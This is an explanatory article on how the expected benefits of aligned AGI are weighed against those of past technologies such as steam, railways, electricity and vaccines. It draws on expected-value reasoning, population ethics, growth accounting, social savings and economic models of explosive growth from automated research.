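# How the expected benefits of aligned AGI are compared with those of other technologies

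## What is being compared, and the argument in outline

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. AI is aligned when it reliably pursues what its developers or users intend. Some philosophers, economists and AI developers argue that aligned AGI could do more for people than electricity, antibiotics or any other technology, even after allowing for a real chance of failure. They compare technologies by expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A vaccine programme with a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives, and otherwise saving none, has an expected value of 100 lives, the same as a programme certain to save 100.

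### The terms

Researchers disagree about where AGI begins. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, define it as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans, including most of the economically valuable work that people do remotely. They add that other authors' definitions are not equivalent to theirs. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which they score on ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning and memory. They say this describes human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI. The difference matters here because the benefits in dispute come from AI that can do the work of a structural biologist, a chip designer and a tax lawyer, and one educated adult cannot do all three jobs.

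*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects definitions of this kind, arguing that human abilities are not really general and that a test of cognitive tasks leaves out physical ones such as locomotion. The first objection is mostly about terminology, but the second bears directly on benefits, because someone or something still has to run the clinical trials and build the power stations.

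Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in practically every field. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom excludes the chess computer Deep Blue, which was good at only one thing, and the scientific community, which is too loosely connected to count as a single intellect. He attributes the most dramatic benefits, such as an end to ageing and disease, to superintelligence rather than to human-level AI. An argument that expects these benefits from AGI therefore has to show that AGI would lead to superintelligence. Bostrom thought this might happen quickly, perhaps within days.

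Alignment does not guarantee that the intended aims are good. Bostrom describes the danger of a superintelligence that faithfully serves only the small group that built it. Such a system would be aligned with its builders. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) adds that systems that each behave well can still cause harm together, through competition and feedback, and that a harmless request can become dangerous later. In his example, an AI helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction, and a new pathogen then emerges that relies on a closely related interaction.

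An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom describes four kinds of existential catastrophe. Humanity might die out early, survive without ever reaching the level of technology open to it, reach that level in a badly and irreparably flawed way, or reach it in good shape and then ruin its prospects. Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the word "early" is needed because the heat death of the universe will end humanity at some point anyway, so extinction as such cannot be what makes the catastrophe. Misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone, but a permanent halt to technological progress would also be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, so there is existential risk on both sides of the comparison.

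### Where the argument comes from

The British statistician I. J. Good predicted in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "explosion" of progress, ending in either utopia or the extermination of the human race. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he expected medicine to make giant strides every month and guessed that all this would happen in 1978. His best-known remark, from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), is that the first machine to far surpass every human intellect would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People who quote the remark often omit that condition, as Yudkowsky does in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). The novelist and mathematician Vernor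 Vinge objected in *Technological Singularity* (1993) that such a machine would be no more humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Bostrom later turned these speculations into an ethical argument. He listed the technologies that superintelligence would speed up, and in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) he estimated how many future lives might depend on advanced technology.

### The argument in steps

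1. An aligned AGI could do most intellectual work, including scientific research.
2. It would therefore speed up progress in other technologies.
3. The resulting gains in output, in health or in the number of lives would be very large.
4. The chance of this is not negligible.
5. So the expected benefit of aligned AGI exceeds that of other technologies.

Step 2 separates AGI from a technology such as a better battery, which improves the things that run on batteries. A machine researcher could improve batteries, vaccines and the next machine researcher. Even enthusiasts disagree about how much faster progress would be. Bostrom expected superintelligence to quickly develop any technology that people can now foresee. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has predicted that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, about ten times the usual pace. Lockwood's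 *From Machines of Loving Grace* quotes and agrees with a passage in which Amodei is very sceptical of getting 100 years of progress in one.

Yudkowsky's paper shows how step 2 could fail while step 1 is true. He takes a number from nuclear physics, k, which is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor releases. The chain reaction dies out if k is below one and grows if k is above one. He then uses k for the amount of further gain that each gain in machine intelligence produces. If k is below one, progress peters out. Engineers could build millions of equivalents of the mathematician John von Neumann and get only a little more science than from one, because the easy discoveries have already been made. If k is slightly above one, economic growth gradually speeds up. If it is far above one, a single system could improve itself very quickly.

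In Yudkowsky's fizzle scenario, such machines would not be worth the cost of building. That part now looks wrong, since Casper and colleagues report that revenues from the most advanced models grew by over 400 percent in a year. Sales do not measure returns to research, though, and an editor of the volume that carried Good's 1962 essay raised a simpler doubt, that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good machine would take a very long time to solve them. Still, step 2 does not depend on an explosion, since a k slightly above one would be enough.

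### Three claims of rising strength

"Output, health or the number of lives" in step 3 covers claims that differ enormously in size and in what they assume.

The most modest claim is that AI will add more to living standards than electricity did. The economist Charles Jones writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that AI will likely be the most transformative technology of the modern era. US growth has stayed near 2 percent a year for 150 years, even through electrification, and he thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will raise it. He also expects delays from weak links, which are tasks that hold back total output however cheap or plentiful everything else becomes. The claim requires AI to take over a large share of work and businesses to use it widely and for long enough, but it doesn't require a cure for ageing.

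A much bolder claim is that AI could give people now alive centuries of healthy life. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) uses a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. People now alive would benefit in this way only if ageing can be treated, the treatments arrive before they die, and they can get them. Amodei's compressed century might not be enough, because another hundred years of biology at its ordinary pace might not have produced a cure for ageing.

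The boldest claim is that AI could determine whether vast numbers of future lives exist, at least 10<sup>16</sup> of them on Earth alone by Bostrom's 2013 estimate. This assumes that AGI will change humanity's chances of survival or its long-run course, that the change will last, and that it matters whether people who would otherwise never exist get to live. The claim covers harms as well as benefits, since AGI could either bring about those lives or prevent them, so someone could accept it and still think that building AGI would be a terrible mistake.

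Evidence for one claim does not carry over well to the others. If AI doubled the productivity of every office in the world, that would strongly support the claim about living standards but barely change the case for the other two.

The last of the three assumptions about future lives is moral, and philosophers disagree about it. On the total view, an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains, including the wellbeing of people who exist only because of our choices. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, calculates this total as the number of people times their average wellbeing, so a world of 100 people at level 10 is as good as a world of 200 people at level 5. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better if it makes existing people, or people who will exist anyway, better off. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan for this view was "We are in favor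 of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

Each view has a consequence that many people find hard to accept. The total view ranks a large enough population with lives barely worth living above a smaller, flourishing one. A strict person-affecting view implies that creating someone who will only suffer does not make the world worse. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, reports that every existing theory faces serious objections of this kind, and that impossibility theorems show that this is no coincidence. Both views count higher incomes and longer lives for people now alive, but only the total view counts the future lives in full.

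### A benefit on condition of success

In steps 4 and 5, "the chance of this" is several chances multiplied together. Suppose AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving within some period, a 70 percent chance of being aligned if it arrives, and a 40 percent chance of bringing very large gains if it is aligned. The chance of all three is then 14 percent. Bostrom defended only the first of these chances, writing that nobody had good grounds for calling the chance of superintelligence within some living people's lifetimes negligible.

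A bigger gap is that step 5 counts the wins and leaves out the losses. "The benefits of aligned AGI" are what people would get if alignment worked. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes his earlier essay on those benefits in just this way, as the dream of a civilization "where the risks had been addressed". Someone deciding whether to build AGI does not get to choose the aligned kind for certain. If p is the probability of success, B the benefit of success and L the loss from failure, the decision has the value

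expected value = p × B − (1 − p) × L

If success brings a benefit of 10 units, failure brings a loss of 30, and the chance of success is 80 percent, the expected benefit is 8 − 6 = 2 units, a fifth of the benefit from success. At a 70 percent chance of success, it is 7 − 9 = −2. The break-even probability is L / (B + L), where B is the benefit and L is the loss, or 75 percent in this example. It depends only on the size of the loss relative to the benefit, and the three claims above imply very different relative sizes.

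B also depends on whether aligned AGI serves good or bad aims. Suppose an aligned system has a 10 percent chance of doing 10 units of harm instead of 10 units of good. Its average benefit falls from 10 to 8, and the value of the whole decision, at an 80 percent chance of achieving alignment, falls from 2 to 0.4.

Großmann would object to p as well. He argues that nobody can guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions, partly because checking such a property is in general computationally intractable or undecidable. He grants that these are worst-case results and that narrow systems may be easier to check. His objection doesn't defeat an expected-value argument, which needs a probability of success rather than a proof. But any estimate of p is a judgement that no test can fully settle.

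### Total, counterfactual and marginal value

The formula treats a world without AGI as the zero point. Bostrom objects in his 2026 paper that such a world is also dangerous, because people would keep dying of disease and old age. The benefit AGI adds depends on what would have happened without it, and three quantities are easy to confuse.

Suppose an AGI finds a treatment in 2040 that saves 100,000 lives a year. The treatment's total value by 2060 is 2 million lives. Suppose also that human researchers would have found the same treatment in 2050. The AGI's counterfactual value, meaning the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it, is then only the 1 million lives saved in the first ten years. If an extra $1 billion in funding would bring the discovery forward by one month, the marginal value of that money, meaning the value the next $1 billion adds, is about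 8,300 lives.

All three numbers are correct answers to different questions. Comparing the 2 million lives with what an extra billion dollars would do for vaccination overstates AGI's value as a use of that money by a factor of 240.

Bostrom made this counterfactual point in his early work, arguing that superintelligence, if feasible, will probably be built sooner or later. If so, no single company or funder can claim credit for its total benefit. Each can only affect when it arrives and how safely, so *Astronomical Waste* values technology by what people gain when it arrives one second sooner. Older technologies should also be compared with what people would have used instead. Without electric light and motors, people would have kept using gas lamps and steam engines, so the value of electricity is its benefit beyond what those provided.

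## How the benefits of earlier technologies are measured

Estimates of how much poorer the United States would have been in 1890 without railways range from under 3 percent to 27 percent. Most of that difference comes from the choice of method, so any claim that AGI would bring larger benefits than the railways did depends on what is being measured.

### Growth accounting

Growth accounting splits the growth of output per worker into parts and credits each part to a source. The usual starting point is the equation Y = AK<sup>α</sup>L<sup>1−α</sup>, where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital. A is total factor productivity (TFP), or how much output an economy gets from given amounts of capital and labour. It follows that

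growth of output per worker = α × growth of capital per worker + growth of A

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimates a technology's contribution to growth by adding the effect of more capital that embodies it to the effect of efficiency gains in supplying it. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2003) applies this method to Britain. Between 1870 and 1910, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year, and factory steam engines earned about 2.2 percent of national income. The extra engines therefore added 0.022 × 3.9, or about 0.09 percentage points, to annual growth. The annual cost of one horsepower also fell, from £7.9 in 1870 to £4.0 in 1910, in 1900 prices. On 9.7 million horsepower, this saved £38 million, or 1.8 percent of GDP. Spread over 40 years, the saving adds another 0.05 points to annual growth, for a total of 0.14. Including railways raises the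 total to 0.21 points.

The table gives his results for steam and for information and communications technology (ICT), along with the estimate for electricity from Crafts (2002), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*.

| Technology | Place and period | Percentage points added to yearly growth of output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Steam | Britain, 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| Steam | Britain, 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
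| Steam | Britain, 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| Steam | Britain, 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| Steam | Britain, 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Electricity | US, 1899–1929 | 0.54 |
| ICT | US, 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| ICT | US, 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| ICT | US, 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

The rows are not fully comparable. Electricity's 0.54 includes 0.24 points of spillovers, which are gains outside the electrical industry, such as those from factories replacing drive shafts with wires. The other rows leave spillovers out. Without them, electricity added 0.30 points, less than steam did in its best two decades. The ICT figures also use price indices that adjust for the rising quality of computers. Crafts estimates that this adds nearly 0.2 points, but ICT's contribution is still the largest after correcting for both differences.

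Steam's largest effect on productivity came about 80 years after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. Watt's engines ran at low pressure and burned a lot of coal, and in 1830 Britain still got as much power from water as from steam. High-pressure engines needed better boilers, which textile mills could not buy until the 1840s. For electricity, the lag was about 40 years from the first commercial power stations. Information and communications technology raised productivity sooner, and Kishtainy (2025) suggests in *A New Industrial Revolution?* that AI may do so too, although its measured contribution has so far been modest. OECD economists, in work summarised by the Canadian research centre CSLS, expect AI to add 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points a year to US total factor productivity growth over a decade.

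Growth accounting can overstate what a technology added. It credits steam with everything that steam engines produced, although the money spent on them would otherwise have bought something else useful. It can also understate the benefit, because GDP leaves out much of what people gain from new products. Crafts (2003), in *Quantifying the Contribution of Technological Change to Economic Growth in Different Eras*, cites an estimate that mobile phones gave Americans $111 billion in consumer surplus in 1999, the value to buyers above what they paid.

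### Social savings

The economic historian Robert Fogel wanted to know whether the American economy could have managed without railways. He estimated their social saving, which is the extra amount society would have had to pay to do the same things without the invention:

social saving = (old cost − new cost) × quantity used after the invention

If a million people buy something for $8 that used to cost $10, the social saving is $2 million.

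The results surprised historians who thought steam and railways drove the era's economic growth. Crafts reports von Tunzelmann's estimate that Britain's national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 percent lower without Watt's engine. Hawke put the social saving from railways in England and Wales in 1850 at £9.7 million, which was under 2 percent of Britain's GDP of £523 million. Fogel's upper limit for the saving from American rail freight in 1890 was 4.7 percent.

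These numbers depend heavily on how goods would have moved without railways. Leunig (2010) notes in *Social Savings* that Fogel's figure would have exceeded a third of national income if horse-drawn wagons had been the only alternative. It was far lower because America had canals. In Mexico and Brazil, which had few canals, estimates run from about 20 to 40 percent of national income, although the railways themselves were much the same.

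Social savings usually overstate the benefit to users, because people do less of something when it costs more. Suppose a traveller takes ten train trips a year at £1 each but would have taken only one coach trip at £10, and that the number of trips she takes is inversely proportional to the price. The social saving is £9 × 10 = £90. But she would not have paid £100 for ten coach trips, and her gain in consumer surplus is about £23. In *Time is money*, Leunig (2006) finds such a gap for British rail passengers in 1912, with a social saving of 14 percent of national income and a consumer surplus of 6 percent.

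For this reason many economists treated a social saving as an upper limit. *Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) shows that it isn't one. In nineteenth-century American counties, manufacturers' spending on materials, labour and capital averaged about 80 percent of their revenue. An extra dollar of inputs therefore yielded about $1.25 of output, so factories were producing too little. When railways gave them access to more customers and suppliers, they expanded, and the economy gained the difference. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that losing this gain would have reduced national output in 1890 by 5.5 percent, on top of the 2.7 percent direct loss from more expensive transport, a figure they take from Fogel. The total, 8.2 percent, is about three times Fogel's estimate.

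For their figure of 27 percent, they assume instead that fewer people would have moved to the United States without railways. Workers in that scenario are as well off as they really were, so whether the whole 27 percent counts as a loss depends on how one values a larger population.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg also estimate that railway owners captured only 7 percent of the social return on their investment. The revenue of the companies that sell a technology can therefore be a very poor measure of its benefit.

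### The return on research as a whole

Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, avoid the problem of separating one invention from another by taking all of them together. They imagine that a country stops all research for one year and then carries on with exactly the same projects. It saves a year's research spending, but from then on it reaches every level of productivity a year late. The ratio of the benefit of research to its cost is

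benefit per dollar = (g / r) / (x / y)

Here g is the yearly growth of income per person, r is the discount rate (the percentage by which a benefit's value falls with each year of delay), and x/y is research spending as a share of GDP. Dividing g by r gives the present value of a gain that lasts forever.

The calculation for the United States uses a growth rate (g) of 1.8 percent, a discount rate (r) of 5 percent and research spending (x/y) of 2.7 percent of GDP. A permanent gain of 1.8 percent is worth 0.018 / 0.05, or 36 percent of a year's GDP. Dividing this by the 2.7 percent spent on research gives 13.3, so each dollar of research brings about 13 dollars of benefit. At a discount rate of 1 percent it would bring about 67 dollars, and at 10 percent about 7.

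The calculation includes failed projects as well as successes, unlike case studies of famous inventions. But it attributes all growth to formal research and assumes that the benefits arrive immediately. Jones and Summers correct for these and other simplifications one at a time.

| Change to the calculation | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| None | $13.3 |
| Benefits arrive after 10 years | $8.1 |
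| Benefits arrive after 20 years | $4.9 |
| Costs include all the added capital needed to put new ideas to use | $4.0 |
| Official figures overstate inflation by 0.65 points a year | $18.1 |
| Benefits include longer lives | $15.8 to $31.9 |
| All OECD countries in place of the US alone | $31.8 |

They also consider improvements that cost nothing, such as those that workers discover on the job. If half of all productivity growth came from these, the return on research would halve. Overall, they judge a return of 5 dollars per dollar spent on research to be a conservative estimate, and reasonable allowances for health or mismeasured inflation can raise it to 10 or even 20.

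These are all average returns. Someone deciding whether to fund more research needs the marginal return, which could be lower if the best projects are already funded. Jones and Summers reply that funders are bad at telling which projects are the best. At one prominent venture capital firm, the partners' first scores for start-ups barely predicted how well each later did. If that is typical, the next project should be about as good as the average one. However, studies of growth find that it takes more and more research effort to keep productivity growing at the same rate, which suggests diminishing returns. The difficulty of predicting which projects will succeed doesn't really explain this away, because returns can fall for all projects even if nobody can rank them.

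### Lives

An infant saved by a vaccine adds almost nothing to that year's GDP. Economists use the value of a statistical life (VSL) to express the benefit of preventing deaths in dollars. It is the amount people pay for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one life. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) uses this value for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the rise reflects higher prices and incomes.

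American life expectancy rose from 47 years in 1900 to 78.5 in 2018. Jones and Summers report that, even with a rather low value of $3 million per life in 1990 dollars, the economist William Nordhaus found that each year's gain from longer lives was worth more than the measured growth in consumption. A comparison based on GDP alone could therefore miss half of technology's benefits to people, though not all of the increase in life expectancy came from new technology.

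*Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* (Shattock et al., 2024) models fifty years of the World Health Organization's immunisation programme and estimates that vaccination has prevented 154 million deaths since 1974, 146 million of them among children under five. Valuing each prevented death at $14.2 million gives a total of about $2,200 trillion, nearly 20 years of current world output.

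That product illustrates the limits of the VSL better than it measures the worth of vaccines. The $14.2 million reflects what Americans will pay to avoid small risks, and many of the children lived in countries where parents had far less to spend. A lower value for poorer countries would fit what people there can pay, but it would also count a child's life for less because her parents were poor. The right value for children is disputed even within one country. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed valuing children's lives at twice the adult figure, and a notice in the Federal Register (2026) quotes the economist Kip Viscusi's objection that there is "no sound rationale" for its approach. Counting deaths prevented or years of life gained avoids these choices, but those counts can't be added to a gain in income.

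*How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman et al., 2008) estimated that nitrogen fertiliser made from ammonia was feeding about 48 percent of humanity, or more than 3 billion people. Some writers overstate this as billions of lives saved, because without the fertiliser farmers would have ploughed more land, people would have eaten less meat, and many of the 3 billion would never have been born. The total view counts their lives as a benefit of fertiliser, while a person-affecting view mostly doesn't.

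### Why steam's numbers are so small

Von Tunzelmann's estimate of a 0.1 percent social saving from steam is for 1800, when Watt's engines supplied only about 12,000 horsepower. By 1907 Britain had 9.7 million horsepower of steam and 178,000 of water power, and no plausible number of water wheels could have made up the difference. Leunig thinks it unlikely that steam's social saving stayed so low as the century went on. Even a technology that makes a task far cheaper has little effect on national income while that task is a tiny part of the economy.

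Small yearly gains also add up. The figures in the first table, when compounded, imply that steam raised British output per worker by about 23 percent between 1760 and 1910. ICT raised the productivity of American business by more than that in under 30 years. Both gains are far too small to explain why American income per person is now about 25 times what it was in 1820.

The value of each invention depends on which others people already have. By Fogel's figures, losing the railways but keeping the canals would have reduced national income by a few percent, while losing both would have reduced it by more than a third. So the social savings of separate inventions do not add up to the value of having them all. Innovation as a whole could have been vital even if, as Fogel concluded, "no single innovation was vital for economic growth in the nineteenth century."

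Crafts (2021) argues in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* that the essence of the industrial revolution was "the invention of a new method of invention", which did little for productivity at first but sped up technological progress in the long run. He had earlier estimated that annual growth in British output per worker rose by a little under half a percentage point after 1780. An extra half point of growth a year raises output per worker by 5 percent over ten years and multiplies it by 2.7 over 200 years.

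Crafts thinks AI could also raise the productivity of research. If it does, the return on research as a whole is a better benchmark for AGI than the social saving of the steam engine. This is a reason not to dismiss AI for its modest measured effects so far. But it isn't evidence that those effects will grow, because technologies that never become important also have small effects early on.

### The value of a permanent gain

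The g/r formula also gives a value for any single technology that permanently raises output. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a permanent gain of 1 percent is worth 0.01 / 0.05, or a fifth of one year's output, and a permanent doubling is worth 20 years' output. In an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, about as much as the United States, these gains are worth $6 trillion and $600 trillion.

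Both figures assume that output would otherwise stay flat. If output would grow by 1.8 percent a year anyway, the gain grows at the same rate, and the right divisor is the discount rate minus the growth rate (r − g), or 3.2 percent. The 1 percent gain is then worth about 0.31 years' output, or $9.4 trillion, and the doubling about 31 years' output, or $940 trillion. The benefit-cost ratio for research stays the same, because growth raises its costs and benefits in the same proportion. The doubling is worth exactly 100 times as much as the 1 percent gain only if an extra dollar matters equally to people no matter how rich they already are.

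Delay takes away much of this value. If the doubling came all at once after 40 years, the lag Crafts found for electricity, it would be worth about 9 years' output today. After 80 years, as with steam, it would be worth 2.4 years' output, which is still about eight times the value of a 1 percent gain that starts now.

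## How much economic growth AI could add

Economists who study long-run growth attribute most of it to new ideas. A tractor can plough only one field at a time, but every factory can use the same tractor design, so one good idea can raise incomes everywhere. Electricity and computers made researchers more productive, but the researchers were still people, so their number could grow only as fast as population and schooling allowed.

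An AGI could do research, so companies could buy research effort the way they buy machines. New ideas would raise output, the extra output would pay for more computers, and better algorithms would let each computer do more research. This feedback is the main reason to think AI might affect growth differently from electricity, which added about half a percentage point a year to American growth in the early twentieth century.

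AI could add a very large number of researchers. In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), Trammell and Korinek consider AI software that is as capable as a human brain and needs no more computation. The Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers of this kind, roughly the number of human researchers. The stock of those chips has been doubling about every ten months, and five more years at that pace would multiply it by 64.

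### When the feedback speeds up without limit

More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. A standard equation for this is

growth rate of A = c × R<sup>λ</sup> / A<sup>β</sup>

Here A is the level of technology, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress at a given moment, and it is below one if researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The long-run effect of increasing research effort depends only on the ratio λ/β. If that ratio is one third, permanently doubling research effort eventually multiplies the level of technology by 2^(1/3), an increase of about 26 percent.

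Suppose machines do the research, while making goods still requires people. Better technology raises output, which pays for more machine researchers, so research effort rises in proportion to technology. At a ratio of one third, a doubling of research effort brings a third of a doubling in technology. Research effort then rises by a third of a doubling, which brings a further ninth of a doubling in technology, and so on. Each round is smaller than the last, and they add up to half a doubling in technology, or a 41 percent increase. At a ratio of 2, each round would be twice as large as the one before, and growth would keep speeding up. The dividing line is a ratio of one, as it is for k in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor.

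In a model with a ratio above one, output becomes infinite at a definite date. If technology takes 20 years to double, then 10, then 5, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, it doubles infinitely many times within 40 years. Economists call this explosive growth or a singularity. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the result only means that growth speeds up until something outside the model stops it.

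Estimates of the ratio, which Trammell and Korinek collect, fall on both sides of the line.

| What the research improves | λ/β |
|---|---|
| Technology in the whole economy | about 1/3 |
| The same, corrected for the falling average ability of researchers | about 3/5 |
| AI software | above 1 |
| Semiconductors | about 5 |

The correction for ability matters because a company could run many copies of its best AI researcher, whereas a growing human workforce must include less talented people. Even so, neither figure for the whole economy is high enough for automated research to cause explosive growth by itself. With a ratio of one third and a population growing by 1 percent a year, automating research would raise long-run technological growth only from about 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year. The figures for software and semiconductors are high enough, but they leave out any gains those industries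 got from research done elsewhere.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) connects these industries in one model. Progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years.

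The standard equation assumes that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, no matter how many there already are. Trammell (2026) finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, and some steps must wait for others. The same constraint limits how much adding researchers can speed up AI experiments.

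How useful a million AI researchers are therefore depends on the tools for dividing up their work. If those tools improve as fast as the number of researchers grows, the explosion happens as in the standard model. If they improve more slowly, the explosion comes later, or, if they improve slowly enough, growth settles at a higher but steady rate. Trammell still thinks an explosion is likely, but says researchers have barely studied how fast such tools improve.

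Commercial incentives may also limit growth. A company pays for research because it expects to profit from an invention until someone makes a better one. If inventions came ever faster, that period would shrink towards zero, leaving companies with almost no reason to pay for research.

### Machines that build machines

Trammell and Korinek are more confident about the effect of automating production. If machines can make goods and more machines without people, the stock of machines can grow by itself. A technical note from the funder Coefficient Giving gives the growth rate of such an economy as

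growth rate = s × q − δ

where s is the share of output that people invest, q is the yearly output from each dollar of machines, and δ is the share of machines that wears out each year. With an investment share of 20 percent, 50 cents of output per dollar of machines and 5 percent wear, the economy grows by 5 percent a year. That is fast for a rich country but far from an explosion. If each dollar of machines produced $1.50 a year, growth would be 25 percent, and output would double about every three years.

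Full automation brings very fast growth only if machines also become much more productive or people invest much more. Automating research could make machines that productive. In Trammell and Korinek's standard case, automating both production and research leads to explosive growth no matter how quickly ideas get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu also argue in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) that automating both could have this result.

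Trammell and Korinek accept that limits on land, metals and energy could eventually stop growth, but they expect a long period of acceleration first. They say that natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, and that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth. If resources kept a 5 percent share and machines did everything else, output could grow 20 times as fast as technology, compared with about 1.5 times today.

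### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, accept that automation produces ideas and that ideas produce more automation, but they think weak links will make the process slow. For example, a hospital with software that reads every scan instantly still can't treat many more patients without more nurses.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which the use of one task relative to another rises when its relative price falls by 1 percent. If σ is above one, people switch so readily to a task that gets cheaper that its share of their spending rises. If σ is below one, the tasks are complements, and that share falls.

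Jones and Tonetti cite the history of computers as evidence that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one. A chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. They also cite studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital, most of which find an elasticity between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that this elasticity is an upper limit for the one between tasks, for which they choose 0.3.

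If some tasks become completely free and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>

where s is the share of output that those tasks account for now. (This s is unrelated to the investment share above.) At an elasticity of 0.5 the exponent is one, which leaves 1/(1 − s). The arithmetic is then the same as for a job done in steps. If a job takes 100 hours and half of them go to programming, instant programming cuts it to 50 hours, and a worker can finish twice as many jobs.

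| Share of output made free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | × 1.005 | × 1.009 | × 1.02 | × 1.06 |
| 50% | × 1.19 | × 1.35 | × 2 | × 8 |
| 90% | × 1.8 | × 2.7 | × 10 | × 1,000 |
| 99% | × 3.2 | × 7.2 | × 100 | × 1,000,000 |

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American output, so making it free would raise output by about 2 percent if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. At the same elasticity, making the first 90 percent of the economy free multiplies output by ten, and making the next 9 percent free multiplies it by ten again, so growth in this kind of model can stay modest for decades and then become enormous.

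The choice of elasticity matters just as much. Jones and Tonetti consider AI that does half of all paid work, which is a third of the economy, for free. Output rises by a little under a fifth at their elasticity of 0.3, and by half at 0.5. The blog Conversable Economist reports a more cautious calculation by Jones, in which replacing half of all economic inputs raises GDP by only 19 percent, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.2.

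The formula behind these gains also holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed, but the people and machines that AI replaced could move to those tasks and increase it. If they were just as useful there, the exponent would become 1/(1 − σ). At an elasticity of 0.5, making half of the economy free would then quadruple output instead of doubling it. Some would be less useful in their new tasks, such as programmers who became nurses, so the true gain probably lies between these two figures.

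### Two simulations

Jones and Tonetti first estimate how much past growth came from automation. They conclude that machines have improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost at least 87 percent of their total factor productivity growth through 2023. Better machines alone would have added little growth, because people would still have been doing most of the tasks.

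Jones and Tonetti's first simulation continues this pattern. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would have been at constant growth. They also compare a version in which machines eventually do everything, which ends in explosive growth, with one in which people must always do 3 percent of tasks, which ends in very slow growth. The two versions are indistinguishable for the first 75 years.

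In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where machines improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Economic growth starts at 4.2 percent a year, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. The starting rate is already about twice the historical US average, so the simulation is of limited use as a forecast for the present economy.

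The simulations' results differ because the total strength of the feedback, Φ, is 0.95 in the first and 2.06 in the second. Growth is explosive when Φ is above one. If Φ is below one and people keep a vanishing share of tasks, growth settles at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. With population growing by 1 percent a year, growth eventually reaches 19 percent a year for a Φ of 0.95 and 9 percent for a Φ of 0.90. Even the cautious simulation can therefore end in extremely fast growth, but too late to have much effect on people alive today.

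Jones and Tonetti label their paper preliminary and warn that the numbers may change, and some already have. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of a talk they gave in February 2026, reports a lead for machines of 5 points a year, compared with 3.6 in the March version of the paper. In Jones's slides from May, growth in the faster simulation reaches 13.0 percent, up from 9.6 percent in March.

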